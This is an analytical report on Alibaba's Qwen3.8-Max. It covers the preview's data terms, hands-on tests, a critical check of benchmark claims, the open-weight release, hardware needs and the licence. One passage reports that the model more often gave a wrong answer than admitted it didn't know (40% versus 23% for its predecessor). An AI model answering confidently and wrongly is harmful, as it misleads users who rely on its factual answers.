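The data terms individuals accepted in July, when Alibaba launched the Personal Edition on the same day as the preview, may differ from the November terms, because Alibaba has since changed the edition's prices and quotas. Two facts still suggest the July terms were similar. In May, Alibaba's older subscription for individual developers, Coding Plan, required users to authorise the use of their data. Alibaba Cloud's *FAQ* for the Team Edition also commits Alibaba to not training on teams' conversations, but says only that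 the service agreement governs individuals' data. A programmer who pasted an employer's private code into the Personal Edition in July should have assumed that Alibaba could learn from it, unless the agreement they accepted said otherwise.

The no-training promise also didn't limit where Alibaba processed the data. The international Team Edition ran from Singapore, but Alibaba could run the computation anywhere in the world. It made customers responsible for complying with laws on sending data across borders. A European company would have needed legal advice before entering any customer records into the preview, even with Team seats.

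### Testing a model that could change

Trilogy AI reported that on 19 July the Personal Edition's documentation included a warning that Alibaba would keep upgrading the preview and later remove or replace it. If two developers got different results a week apart, they couldn't tell whether Alibaba had changed the model or the difference was due to chance. Trilogy AI therefore recommended recording the date, the service used, the reasoning settings and the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, time limits and instructions during a test.

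No one can now repeat a July test of the preview, even with careful notes. Verdent's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) reported in August that Alibaba had redirected requests for the preview to the finished model after the full release. A developer whose settings file still had the preview's name was using a different model from the one they had tested.

The ban on scripts was the bigger obstacle to measuring the model's performance. A typical coding benchmark contains hundreds of tasks. A script sends each one to the model, runs the code that comes back and records whether it works, often several times because a model's answers vary. If each task took ten minutes by hand, a single run through 500 of them would take about 83 hours. Token Plan subscribers could try a few tasks manually, but the terms didn't let them automate a full benchmark.

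This restriction applied to Token Plan keys but may not have covered every way of reaching the model. ByteFuture offered the preview through its own API service, Token Station, and its *First look* described a test in which a program checked the answers. ByteFuture said it charged Alibaba's rate without a markup, but also noted that Alibaba had published no standard API price. It didn't explain its arrangement with Alibaba. A tester using Token Station might have been able to automate a benchmark, but the model could still have changed partway through.

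### The hands-on tests

Trilogy AI published the most informative test of the preview. It gave Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3 copies of two software projects with a total of 269 files. One project generates video clips from text and the other edits video. Their functions overlapped, so each model had to decide which project should handle planning, generation and final editing. Each model also had to design the data format that would connect the projects, write a plan for the change and cite exact lines of code to support its claims.

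Both models worked in the coding tool OpenCode with the same instructions, a 60-minute limit and read-only access to files. Reviewers scored the reports without knowing which model wrote each one, and the reports were checked separately for factual errors. K3 scored 83 out of 100 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 80.

The two models recommended the same division of work, and most of the gap came from the details of the data format. Qwen3.8-Max's version recorded more of what a developer would need to recreate a video clip, including the model, prompt, random seed and cost. K3's kept better track of revisions, failed attempts and replaced clips. Trilogy AI thought a combination of the two designs was better than either, which suggests that developers could use a cheap preview to get a second opinion on a difficult decision.

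Qwen3.8-Max made 44 tool calls, such as searching the code or opening a file, and none failed. K3 made 53, two of which the test's rules blocked, but it finished sooner and used fewer tokens. Neither model invented a file or a function. Qwen3.8-Max's report contained 354 citations and K3's 274, but both made seven groups of claims that went further than the code supported. Developers who used the preview to review a codebase would still have had to check its conclusions.

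A three-point gap from one attempt per model is very weak evidence of which is better. Language models give different answers to the same question, and a second attempt could have reversed the order. The difference in speed is also hard to interpret, because each model ran on its own company's service and launch-day traffic may have slowed either one. According to Tabbit's review of the test (2026), Trilogy AI did not publish the complete prompt or the full transcripts, so other people can reproduce the general method but not the exact test.

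ByteFuture's test was much smaller. It gave three short problems to Qwen3.8-Max, K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6: a standard programming puzzle about trapped rainwater, a probability question about coloured balls, and a function with a missing line. All three models solved all three problems. A model that solves half of such problems would get all three right one time in eight. ByteFuture described the tasks as too small to separate the leading models.

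Qwen3.8-Max answered at a steady speed, taking 7.3 to 8.0 seconds each time. GPT-5.6 took 4.2 to 13.5 seconds and K3 took 12.5 to 31.5. Each model had one attempt per problem, so these times may reflect how busy each service was. ByteFuture also sells access to all three models, so it had a commercial reason to encourage people to try the new one.

Neither test included Claude Fable 5, so neither measured how close Qwen3.8-Max came to first place. Trilogy AI's result is weak evidence against Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.8-Max ranked second, above K3. It is better evidence that the preview could read a large, unfamiliar codebase and produce a useful analysis, which many developers would have wanted to know before subscribing.

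### What each kind of developer could do with it

Individual programmers got the best deal, especially in the United States. A new Qoder user in California could spend the trial's 300 Credits during working hours at a fiftieth of the normal rate, without buying anything. It made sense to start with the trial and pay for Token Plan only if the model proved useful in a preferred tool such as Claude Code. The Personal Edition's data terms mattered little for open-source code or a hobby project. The low price was a poor reason to switch permanently, though, because a job that cost 1 Credit at the discounted night rate would cost 50 at Qoder's standard rate.

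Researchers could explore the model's behavior but couldn't produce a score that others could check. They also had reason to avoid the Personal Edition. If its July terms resembled the November ones, Alibaba could use any unpublished test questions they entered to improve its models, and a later Qwen model might then do well on those questions because it had trained on them. A $30 Team seat avoided this problem. For work that others needed to repeat, K3 was the better subject once its weights were out, at least for researchers with access to enough hardware.

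Companies that planned to run Qwen3.8-Max on their own machines could use the preview to decide whether the model was worth waiting for. A sensible approach was to buy a Team seat, try a few dozen real tasks by hand and keep the results to compare with the downloadable version, though that version could differ from the preview.

It was too early for these companies to buy hardware, because Alibaba still hadn't released the weights or a licence on 1 August, according to *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and a Week That Reset the Open-Weight Frontier*. The article also warned that reports of a Qwen3.8 release on 27 July had confused it with the release of Moonshot's K3. Moonshot recommended running K3 on 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, which gave a rough idea of what a model of this size might need. A company that couldn't wait could start with K3.

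The preview was least useful to teams that wanted to build the model into a product. They could use it to help write the software, but Token Plan's terms stopped them from connecting it to their customers. Until Alibaba published a price per token on 3 August, they could only estimate their costs from other models' prices. For example, 100,000 requests a month, each with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, would have cost $4,500 with K3, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The same requests would have cost $3,250 at Qwen3.7-Max's prices. Both figures are before any savings from caching.

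## The full release of 3 August: benchmarks, price and the claim to second place

Alibaba launched the finished Qwen3.8-Max on Monday 3 August, fifteen days after the preview. Developers could now build it into their own products at a published price. Alibaba had claimed in July that only Claude Fable 5 was better, and developers could now check this against a table of benchmark scores and, within days, independent tests. The results put Qwen3.8-Max among the top few models, but they support second place only for a few kinds of work.

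### An API and a price

Alibaba (2026) offered the model to developers worldwide through an API on Model Studio, its cloud service for AI models. A shop's website could now send customers' questions to Qwen3.8-Max, and a tester could use a script to run the model on hundreds of tasks, both of which Token Plan's terms had ruled out. Like Token Plan, the API accepted requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, as The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) reported.

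Alibaba also provided several details it had left out in July. It put the number of active parameters at 95 billion, about 4% of the total, the same share as in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. It said the model was built on Qwen3.5 and had a context window of up to one million tokens. It promised to release the weights the following week, and Qwen published them on 12 August. Alibaba still did not disclose the training data.

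The newsletter article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* listed the price per million tokens as $2 for input, $6 for output and $0.25 for cached tokens. Uncached input and output tokens cost 20% less than with Qwen3.7-Max, and cached tokens cost half as much. A workload of 100,000 monthly requests would have cost $2,600 with Qwen3.8-Max before any savings from caching, compared with $3,250 with Qwen3.7-Max and $4,500 with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

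That comparison assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is reasonable for short questions but not for agents. According to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task on a test of office work, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max. Each step resends the conversation so far, so input tokens grew fifteenfold. Across Artificial Analysis's main index, the average task cost $1.14 with Qwen3.8-Max, $0.53 with Qwen3.7-Max and $0.86 with K3.

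The shop with short customer questions therefore saved money by moving to the new model, while a company that ran agents could have paid twice as much as before. Developers could partly control the cost with the reasoning effort setting, which has three levels and defaults to the highest. Artificial Analysis's cost figures don't show how well the model performs at the lower levels.

### The end of the preview discount

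Alibaba automatically redirected preview users' requests to the finished model, but they had to pay more for it. Qoder (2026) returned to its standard multiplier of 0.5 during the day and charged 0.25 between 22:00 and 08:00 Beijing time. The example job from the preview period, which uses 100 Credits at a multiplier of 1, went from 5 Credits to 50 by day and from 1 Credit to 25 at night. A new user's 300 trial Credits now covered 12 such jobs at night instead of 300.

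Qoder softened the change with free calls to the model. Anyone who registered between 3 August and 3 September could claim 800, as could individual users who had a paid subscription at any point between 3 July and 2 August. Users who placed a new order between 3 August and 3 September got another 2,000. Qoder estimated that 800 calls would cover about 80 tasks. All the free calls expired at the end of September.

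People who had tried the preview on Qoder's free trial but never paid belonged to neither group. They had registered too early to count as new users and couldn't claim the 800 calls. Teams got the night discount but no free calls. The offers applied only to Qoder, so they didn't help people who had been using the preview in Claude Code through Token Plan.

### Working alone for days

Alibaba promoted Qwen3.8-Max mainly as a model that could work on its own for long periods. In its longest demonstration, the model spent 16 days building a command-line tool called oh-my-cli. The model turned users' requests into a list of jobs, wrote the code, tested it and started again. By 30 July it had made 265 commits, or saved sets of changes, according to The Decoder. In another demonstration, it cut a circuit design for encryption from 8,298 logic gates to 678 over roughly 500 attempts.

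The model also spent about five days working from a research paper about choosing training data. It reproduced the paper's six main results, tested 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME24, a mathematics test. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gain is less than one extra problem solved per attempt.

Alibaba oversold one of these results, writing that the model "outperformed human participants" in a contest to work out what online shoppers wanted, based on their messages and pictures. According to The Decoder, it finished ahead of 458 of the 526 human teams. That is a very good result for 24 hours' work, but the other 68 teams did at least as well.

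Alibaba chose these projects itself, so developers can't tell from them how often the model fails at similar ones. But the projects help explain the higher cost per task. Alibaba had trained the model on jobs lasting several days, and a model that has learned to keep checking and revising its work will use more tokens even when a quick answer would do.

### What Alibaba's benchmarks measured

Qwen's model card for the downloadable version gives scores on 31 benchmarks, with 20 notes on how Qwen obtained them. Five of the best-known benchmarks test quite different abilities.

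Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives an agent a computer's command line and a job such as building a program or repairing a broken system, then checks the result automatically. In SWE-bench Pro, the agent has to fix a bug or add a feature in a real software project, and the benchmark runs the project's tests to check the change. DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, also tests software engineering from start to finish.

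PaperBench tests whether a model can reproduce AI research from the published paper. Alibaba used Code-Dev, a lighter version in which a judge marks the code without running the experiments. GPQA Diamond, which involves no agent work, consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be hard to answer even with a search engine.

| Benchmark (score out of 100) | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max |
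|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 74.5 | 86.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.0 | 64.6 | 60.6 | 67.7 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 21.6 | 56.6 |
| PaperBench (Code-Dev) | 88.8 | 90.5 | 64.8 | 93.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.6 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 92.6 |

The gains over Qwen3.7-Max are large on everything except GPQA Diamond, where the older model had little room to improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index a month later because the best models had saturated it. One question is worth half a point, so the tie with Fable 5 is almost no evidence of which model is better at science.

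The comparisons with rivals depend partly on the harness. For Terminal-Bench, Alibaba ran Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code, with up to five hours per task, and averaged ten attempts. It took Fable 5's score from Artificial Analysis, which had used a different harness, Terminus 2, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from OpenAI, which had used its own Codex. The difference in harness could easily account for a two-point lead over Fable 5.

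Alibaba corrected SWE-bench Pro tasks that it considered faulty and ran every model on the revised set. This is fair to the models in the table, but the 67.7 is not comparable with SWE-bench Pro scores published by other companies. On DeepSWE, Alibaba tried two harnesses and reported the better result, but Qwen3.8-Max still finished more than 13 points behind Fable 5.

Fable 5 may also be somewhat better than its scores indicate. Anthropic's safety filters can pass a flagged request to another model, and Alibaba warned that some of the Fable 5 results might include answers from another model. In the Fable 5 results for a coding benchmark in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

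Alibaba wrote five of the 31 benchmarks. One of them, QwenQoderBench, measures how well a model serves users of Qoder, an Alibaba product. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58.4 on it, behind Fable 5 at 63.1 and Opus 4.8 at 62.7. Alibaba deserves some credit for publishing these scores. It ran the test in Claude Code, which may have helped the two Anthropic models.

### Counting the rows

Counting how often Qwen3.8-Max beat each rival in this table is the simplest way to test the claim that it is "second only to Fable 5". Some scores are missing, so the number of rows available for comparison varies by rival.

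| Rival | Qwen3.8-Max ahead | Level | Behind | The same count without Alibaba's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 7 | 2 | 17 | 6 ahead, 2 level, 13 behind |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 1 | 14 | 9 ahead, 1 level, 13 behind |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 17 ahead, 8 behind |

(The count against Opus 4.8 leaves out Agents' Last Exam, which has two scores. The models tied on one and Qwen3.8-Max won the other.)

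Alibaba was right to put Fable 5 ahead of its own model. Its claim to second place is harder to justify, since GPT-5.6 Sol was level with Qwen3.8-Max on the full table and moderately ahead once Alibaba's own tests are removed. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 or both beat Qwen3.8-Max on 18 of the 31 rows, which is a lot even though a model can be second overall without finishing in the top two every time.

Counting rows is crude because it treats every win as equal, whatever the margin. Qwen3.8-Max beat Fable 5 by 0.7 points on WideSearch, a test of gathering facts from the web, but lost by 12.3 points on SWE-bench Pro. Some rows also overlap. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, appears twice, with and without tools, and Qwen3.8-Max lost to both main rivals each time. Alibaba also chose the rows, and a different selection could have changed the totals.

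Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol are close enough in benchmark wins that the choice of harness could determine which one leads. GPT-5.6 Sol won both Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench, where it ran in Codex, the tool made for it. Qwen3.8-Max won SWE-bench Pro and three of Alibaba's own coding tests, for which the notes mention only Claude Code. Six rows are too few to prove that the harness made the difference. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had run in Codex throughout and won two of those last four, it would have led by 16 rows to 11.

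Developers could learn more from individual benchmark results than from the totals. Anyone maintaining a large codebase had good reason to prefer Fable 5, which led by 12 to 15 points on the coding tests SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and FrontierSWE. A law firm or bank had more reason to try Qwen3.8-Max, which matched or beat both main rivals on the three legal and financial tests and cost much less per token than Anthropic's models.

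The table couldn't show which model was second in the world, because it left out two of the strongest candidates, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3 had been available by API for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026), published that day, reports that the company described it as close to Fable 5 at half the price. Alibaba compared its model with the older Opus 4.8 instead.

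Alibaba made the July claim to second place five days before Opus 5 was released, so it didn't take that model into account. By 3 August the claim was out of date, regardless of how good Qwen3.8-Max was. Alibaba's launch statement called Qwen3.8-Max the most powerful model in the Qwen series and didn't repeat the claim.

### The Intelligence Index: 56 or 58

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. It evaluated Qwen3.8-Max on 5 August, according to the log on its website. The Decoder reported a score of 56, but *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* later gave 58.

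The likely reason is that the index changed on 6 August. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth, which raised scores slightly. Other models in the two reports also rose, with K3 going from 57 to 60, Opus 4.8 from 56 to 57 and Qwen3.7-Max from 46 to 47. Both figures for Qwen3.8-Max are therefore usable if they are compared with scores from the same version of the index. The September snapshot's score of 34, from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*, is not comparable with either figure because it comes from a much harder index.

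| Model | Index, July to 5 August | Index after 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | | 63 |
| Fable 5 | 60 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 60 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | 57 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 46 | 47 |

After the update, Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth. In July, two days before Alibaba's claim, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) listed Fable 5 on 60, GPT-5.6 Sol on 59 and K3 on 57. Against those standings, which did not include Opus 5, the finished Qwen3.8-Max would have tied Opus 4.8 for fourth place with a score of 56.

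Nearly half of the ten-point rise over Qwen3.7-Max came from one test, GDPval-AA. Models produce work typical of a range of occupations, and the test ranks them by comparing their results in pairs. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 20% of the index, the largest share. Qwen3.8-Max's rating on the test rose by 468 points, which adds about 4.7 points to the index on Artificial Analysis's scale. The model also went from 14 steps per task to 64 on this test, so much of the improvement came from using more tokens, which users pay for.

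Qwen3.8-Max had a serious weakness that barely affected its index score: it was more likely than its predecessor to give a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In Artificial Analysis's test of this, it answered about 31% of the questions correctly, roughly the same as its predecessor. On the remaining questions, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 40% of the time, up from 23%. Because this measure makes up only 4% of the index, the change lowered the model's score by about 0.7 points. For a company that planned to let the model answer customers' factual questions, the change mattered far more than the difference between fourth and fifth place.

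Alibaba's claim to second place is strongest on GDPval-AA. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gave Qwen3.8-Max a rating of 1,739, behind Opus 5 on 1,846 and Fable 5 on 1,743. Excluding Opus 5, it ranked second to Fable 5. The four-point gap between them means a judge would prefer Fable 5's work about 50.6% of the time, so the two were practically equal. Qwen3.8-Max also had the highest score of any model, 51.3%, on a test in which agents handle requests from simulated bank customers.

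### Arena's rankings

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the voting site, formerly called LMArena, added Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August to its leaderboards for text, vision and front-end coding, which builds the part of a website or app that users see. In its launch statement, Alibaba gave the first results as fifth for text, second for vision and fourth for front-end coding.

Vision was the model's strongest category. It ranked second with a score of 1,301, behind Fable 5 at 1,315, a gap at which voters would choose Fable 5 about 52% of the time. Opus 5, which came out after Alibaba claimed second place, had been on the vision leaderboard since 27 July and ranked lower.

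In front-end coding, Qwen3.8-Max scored 1,667, behind Opus 5 (1,686) and K3 (1,675). The gaps are small, but K3's lead is awkward for Alibaba, which had implied in July that its model was better than K3. By 10 August, Qwen3.8-Max had slipped to sixth on the overall leaderboard, according to Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Other Chinese AI Models Shine in Arena Rankings* (2026). It was eighth in coding, two places behind K3.

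Arena measures what people prefer, which isn't always what is correct. A voter can see that one web page looks better than another but may not notice a wrong date in a long answer. Arena's rankings are good evidence about visual work and conversation, and weaker evidence about the long agent tasks that Alibaba was selling the model for.

### How much of the claim survives

The best independent evidence contradicts the claim that Qwen3.8-Max was "second only to Fable 5" overall. The model came fifth on the Intelligence Index and would have come fourth without Opus 5. Alibaba's own table doesn't support the claim either, because it shows a near tie with GPT-5.6 Sol and omits K3.

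The evidence supports narrower versions of the claim to second place. Qwen3.8-Max was second to Fable 5 in Arena's vision ranking, and second on GDPval-AA among the models available on 19 July. Alibaba could also fairly have said that its model was about as good as Opus 4.8 overall, and cheaper. The Chinese announcement softened the claim with "possibly", but the evidence still points against it. The version in the Hong Kong press, that the model rivalled Fable 5, fits the results for images and office work but not for software engineering.

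Fourth or fifth place was still a large advance for Alibaba, whose previous flagship had scored ten points lower less than three months earlier. Cost mattered more to most buyers than exact rank. K3 scored slightly higher on the index than Qwen3.8-Max and cost about a quarter less per task, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored one point lower than Qwen3.8-Max at about a third of the price.

None of these results measured the July preview. Arena had listed the previews of Qwen3.6-Max and Qwen3.7-Max, but its log has no entry for this one. By the time testers had an API for the finished model, Alibaba had redirected the preview's name to it, so they couldn't run the two versions side by side. Alibaba had said it would keep upgrading the preview, and outsiders don't know how much it changed in those fifteen days.

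The August scores are still some evidence against the July claim. To rank second on the Intelligence Index on 19 July, the preview needed to beat GPT-5.6 Sol's 59, which would have put it at least three points above what the finished model scored on the same version of the index. Two more weeks of work probably didn't make Qwen3.8-Max worse overall, although it did get worse at declining questions it couldn't answer.

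The good results can't be applied to the preview in the same way. People voted on the model that placed second in vision in August, and the preview may have been weaker. The oh-my-cli project does overlap with the preview, since 16 days of work up to 30 July would have begun around 14 July, but it produced no score to compare with another model's. Trilogy AI's single test against K3 is still the best direct measurement of the preview.

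## The weights of August 2026: contents, licence and hardware

Qwen published the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on 12 August 2026, 24 days after the preview began and nine days after the full release. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. It was the first Max-tier model that people outside Alibaba could download and run themselves. But the download lacks some of what Alibaba sells as Qwen3.8-Max, and running it without a heavy loss of quality takes at least eight top-end AI chips. Most developers could run only the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which followed two days later.

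### How the model works

The model passes each token through 92 layers. In each layer, an attention step draws on the earlier text, and a few experts then process the result. According to Qwen's model card, the layers form 23 groups of four, in which the first three layers use linear attention and the fourth uses full attention.

Full attention compares the current token with every earlier one, so it can find an exact detail, such as a function name, 100,000 tokens back. But the server has to store data about every token, which takes a lot of memory in a long conversation. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each new token. The summary takes no more memory for a book than for a paragraph, but it can lose details, which is why the model still has 23 layers of full attention.

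Based on the dimensions on the model card, the 23 full-attention layers store about 47 kilobytes per token at 8-bit precision, or about 12 gigabytes for a conversation of 262,144 tokens. If all 92 layers used full attention, the same conversation would need about 49 gigabytes. A hosting company can therefore fit about four times as many long conversations into the same spare memory.

Each layer has 512 experts. A router picks 10 of them for each token, and an additional shared expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses about 2% of the experts, but the active parameters are 4% of the total because every token also passes through the attention steps. Based on the dimensions in the model card, roughly 51 billion of the 95 billion active parameters are in experts and 44 billion are in everything else. Any large reduction in the model's size would have to come from the experts, which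 hold about 97% of all its parameters.

Because the model builds on Qwen3.5, hosting companies didn't have to wait for new software. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running models on servers, reported that the model worked from the first day with no architecture changes. Its competitor SGLang also supported the model at launch, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026).

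### What the download lacks

Qwen calls Qwen3.8-Max the official version of the model "with more features". The main differences are these:

| Feature | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max | Downloadable Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, images and video | Text only |
| Reasoning before each answer | Optional | Always on |
| Context window | 1 million tokens by default | 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1.01 million |
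| Alibaba's built-in tools | Included | Not included |

Vision is the biggest loss, and users can't restore it by changing a setting because the files contain no vision weights, according to vLLM's recipe for running Qwen3.8. In Philpax's Hacker News thread *Qwen3.8-2.4T*, one developer expected somebody to attach the vision component of a Kimi model, with worse results than the original. Until someone does, a company running its own copy of the model has to convert scanned invoices to text with another program before the model can read them.

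The model also writes out its reasoning before every answer. Users can set the effort to low, medium or "xhigh" (the default), but they can't turn reasoning off. This makes little difference to an agent that works for an hour, but a shop that sorts customers' messages into refunds and deliveries has to pay and wait for reasoning on every message. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* reports that the first word of the answer took about 26 seconds to arrive from the two fastest hosting companies, and 60 seconds from a third.

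Users can extend the downloaded model's context window to a million tokens, according to the model card, and vLLM's recipe gives the command. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* had reported that the download doesn't support a window of that size. Some users will need the extension, because Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and another 131,072 for the final answer on agent tasks. The total of 393,216 tokens is 50% more than the standard window holds, before counting the user's own files.

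The tools missing from the download matter least to programmers. The model can still call tools they supply, such as a search engine or a database, so they lose only the convenience of Alibaba's ready-made ones. The download also doesn't get later improvements automatically. Alibaba updated the hosted model in September without publishing new weights.

### Which scores apply to the download

The download's model card has a table of 31 benchmarks, but Qwen labelled the column "Qwen3.8-Max", which is the hosted model's name, not the download's. NVIDIA added to the confusion by using both names for the same model in a post about running it.

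The download can't process images, so Qwen3.8-Max's second place in Arena's vision ranking in August doesn't apply to it. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba also trained the model to check its work by looking at the finished page. The model's front-end coding score on Arena may therefore not apply to the download either, nor may its results on QwenReactBench and QwenSVGBench, two of Alibaba's own tests that judge how the output looks. Qwen's notes don't include whether the model saw images during those two tests.

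The long-context results are safer to apply to the download because Qwen ran its main long-document test at 256,000 tokens, which fits in the download's standard window. Qwen also used a window of that size for SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE.

The best evidence comes from *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026), NVIDIA's model card for a compressed version of the download. NVIDIA tested the weights at their original 16-bit precision and again after rounding most of them to 4 bits. The table shows NVIDIA's results beside the scores on Qwen's card. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, SciCode tests scientific programming, and AA-LCR consists of questions about long documents.

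| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max, from Qwen | Download at 16 bits, from NVIDIA | Download at 4 bits, from NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 92.6 | 92.55 | 92.58 |
| HLE | 43.6 | 41.43 | 40.55 |
| IFBench | 82.8 | 79.93 | 81.73 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 86.6 | 76.03 | 76.4 |
| SciCode | | 54.44 | 56.21 |
| AA-LCR | | 71.5 | 71.63 |

The download matches the hosted model on science questions but scores two to three points lower on HLE and IFBench, and more than ten points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Different test set-ups could explain most of the Terminal-Bench gap, so it doesn't prove that Alibaba released a weaker model. Qwen gave its model up to five hours per task in Claude Code, while NVIDIA names neither its harness nor its time limit. Still, a developer who runs the download in an ordinary set-up would be wise to plan for a Terminal-Bench score nearer 76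 than 87.

### From parameters to chips

The model's 2.4 trillion parameters take up 4.8 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, 2.4 terabytes at 8 bits and 1.2 terabytes at 4 bits. NVIDIA's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take 35, 18 or 9 of them respectively.

Real deployments need more. The model also needs working memory for conversations, and vLLM's recipe allows about a fifth on top of the weights. The 4-bit files are larger than the simple calculation suggests too, partly because their makers leave some sensitive parts at higher precision. The recipe gives these figures for the H200 and for NVIDIA's newer B300, which has nearly twice as much memory:

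| Precision | Simple estimate | Actual weights | H200 chips for the weights alone | H200 chips in practice | B300 chips in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4.8 TB | 4.9 TB | 35 | 48 | 24 |
| 8-bit | 2.4 TB | 2.5 TB | 18 | 32 | 16 |
| 4-bit | 1.2 TB | 1.45 TB | 9 | 16 | 8 |

Working memory raises the number of H200s needed for the 8-bit version from 18 to 22. The number rises again to 32 because the usual way of splitting the model divides its 64 attention heads equally among the chips, which works with 16 or 32 chips but not 22. H200s come eight to a server, so a company needs four servers for the 8-bit version and two for the 4-bit one. A single server of B300s can run the 4-bit version.

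Alibaba released only 16-bit and 8-bit weights. Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 to work at 4 bits, and a commenter on Hacker News pointed out that this made Qwen's model harder to serve than K3 at launch. LMSYS announced a 4-bit version of Qwen's model on 12 August, and NVIDIA released its own on 27 August. The smallest of the ordinary 4-bit versions is 1.45 terabytes, slightly smaller than K3.

NVIDIA measured almost no harm from rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4. The 4-bit version did slightly better than the original on five of the six tests, which must be chance, and lost 0.9 points on HLE. The chip maker AMD compressed only the experts, which hold nearly all the parameters. AMD's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B Quark MXFP4* reports that its version and the 8-bit original both scored 97.49% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is weaker evidence than NVIDIA's, because a model this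 strong could lose some ability and still get nearly all the problems right. Neither company tested agent work lasting many hours, where small errors have more time to build up.

### Going below 4 bits

Hobbyists can make the model much smaller, but it loses much more quality. Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open models, offers a 397-gigabyte version in its guide to running Qwen3.8. This version uses just over one bit each for most weights, and Unsloth recommends at least 450 gigabytes of memory to run it. It would fit on a single Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, which costs about $10,000.

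Unsloth was still testing these versions of Qwen3.8 when it published the guide. In its figures for other large models, the smallest format agreed with the original on the most likely next word only 66% of the time, and the standard 1-bit format only 79%. Some disagreements are harmless, since two words can mean the same thing. But over a program of several hundred lines, a model that disagrees with the original on about one word in three is in effect a different model. One Hacker News commenter sensibly advised people to choose a model that suits their hardware instead.

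Even a cheap computer can technically run the full version by reading the weights from disk as it needs them. Another commenter estimated a speed of three or four tokens per minute. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take four to six hours, plus the time for the compulsory reasoning before it.

The model is fast on suitable hardware. vLLM measured 133 tokens per second for a single user with the 4-bit version on eight B300-class chips. The speed rose to 304 with the model's small extra component, which predicts several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them together. In a separate test with a set-up that was not especially efficient, 128 simultaneous users each got about 18 tokens per second, somewhat faster than most people read. One server could therefore support quite a large team of programmers.

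### Renting the open model from someone else

Developers without such a server can still benefit from the open weights by using a company that runs the model for them. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, runs the 4-bit version on B300 chips. It charges $2 per million input tokens, $6 for output and $0.20 for cached tokens, and limits each request to 262,144 tokens, including the answer. It provides its own web search and other tools in place of Alibaba's.

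The listings show little sign of the price drop that *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* expected from competition among hosts. Alibaba charges the same $2 and $6 for the hosted model, which also accepts images. Artificial Analysis compared hosts using a 7:2:1 mix of cached, input and output tokens. DigitalOcean cost $1.14 per million tokens, while Fireworks and Modal each cost $1.18. The same mix costs about $1.18 at Alibaba's price for Qwen3.8-Max.

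Open weights give companies a choice of supplier. A company that can't send its data to Alibaba can look for a host with better privacy terms or servers in a suitable country. It can also change hosts without changing models, but it has to check the details of each service. OpenRouter's *Qwen* page lists a context window of just over a million tokens, four times DigitalOcean's limit, so software that works through one service may fail on long documents through another.

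### What the licence allows

Qwen released its Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models under Apache 2.0, but Alibaba wrote its own licence for Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the new licence as similar to the MIT licence, with two extra conditions for large businesses. The MIT licence lets people use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice.

The licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model. Companies that sell access to the model or offer an AI work assistant, including coding tools, need a separate licence from Alibaba if they earn more than $50 million in any 12 consecutive months.

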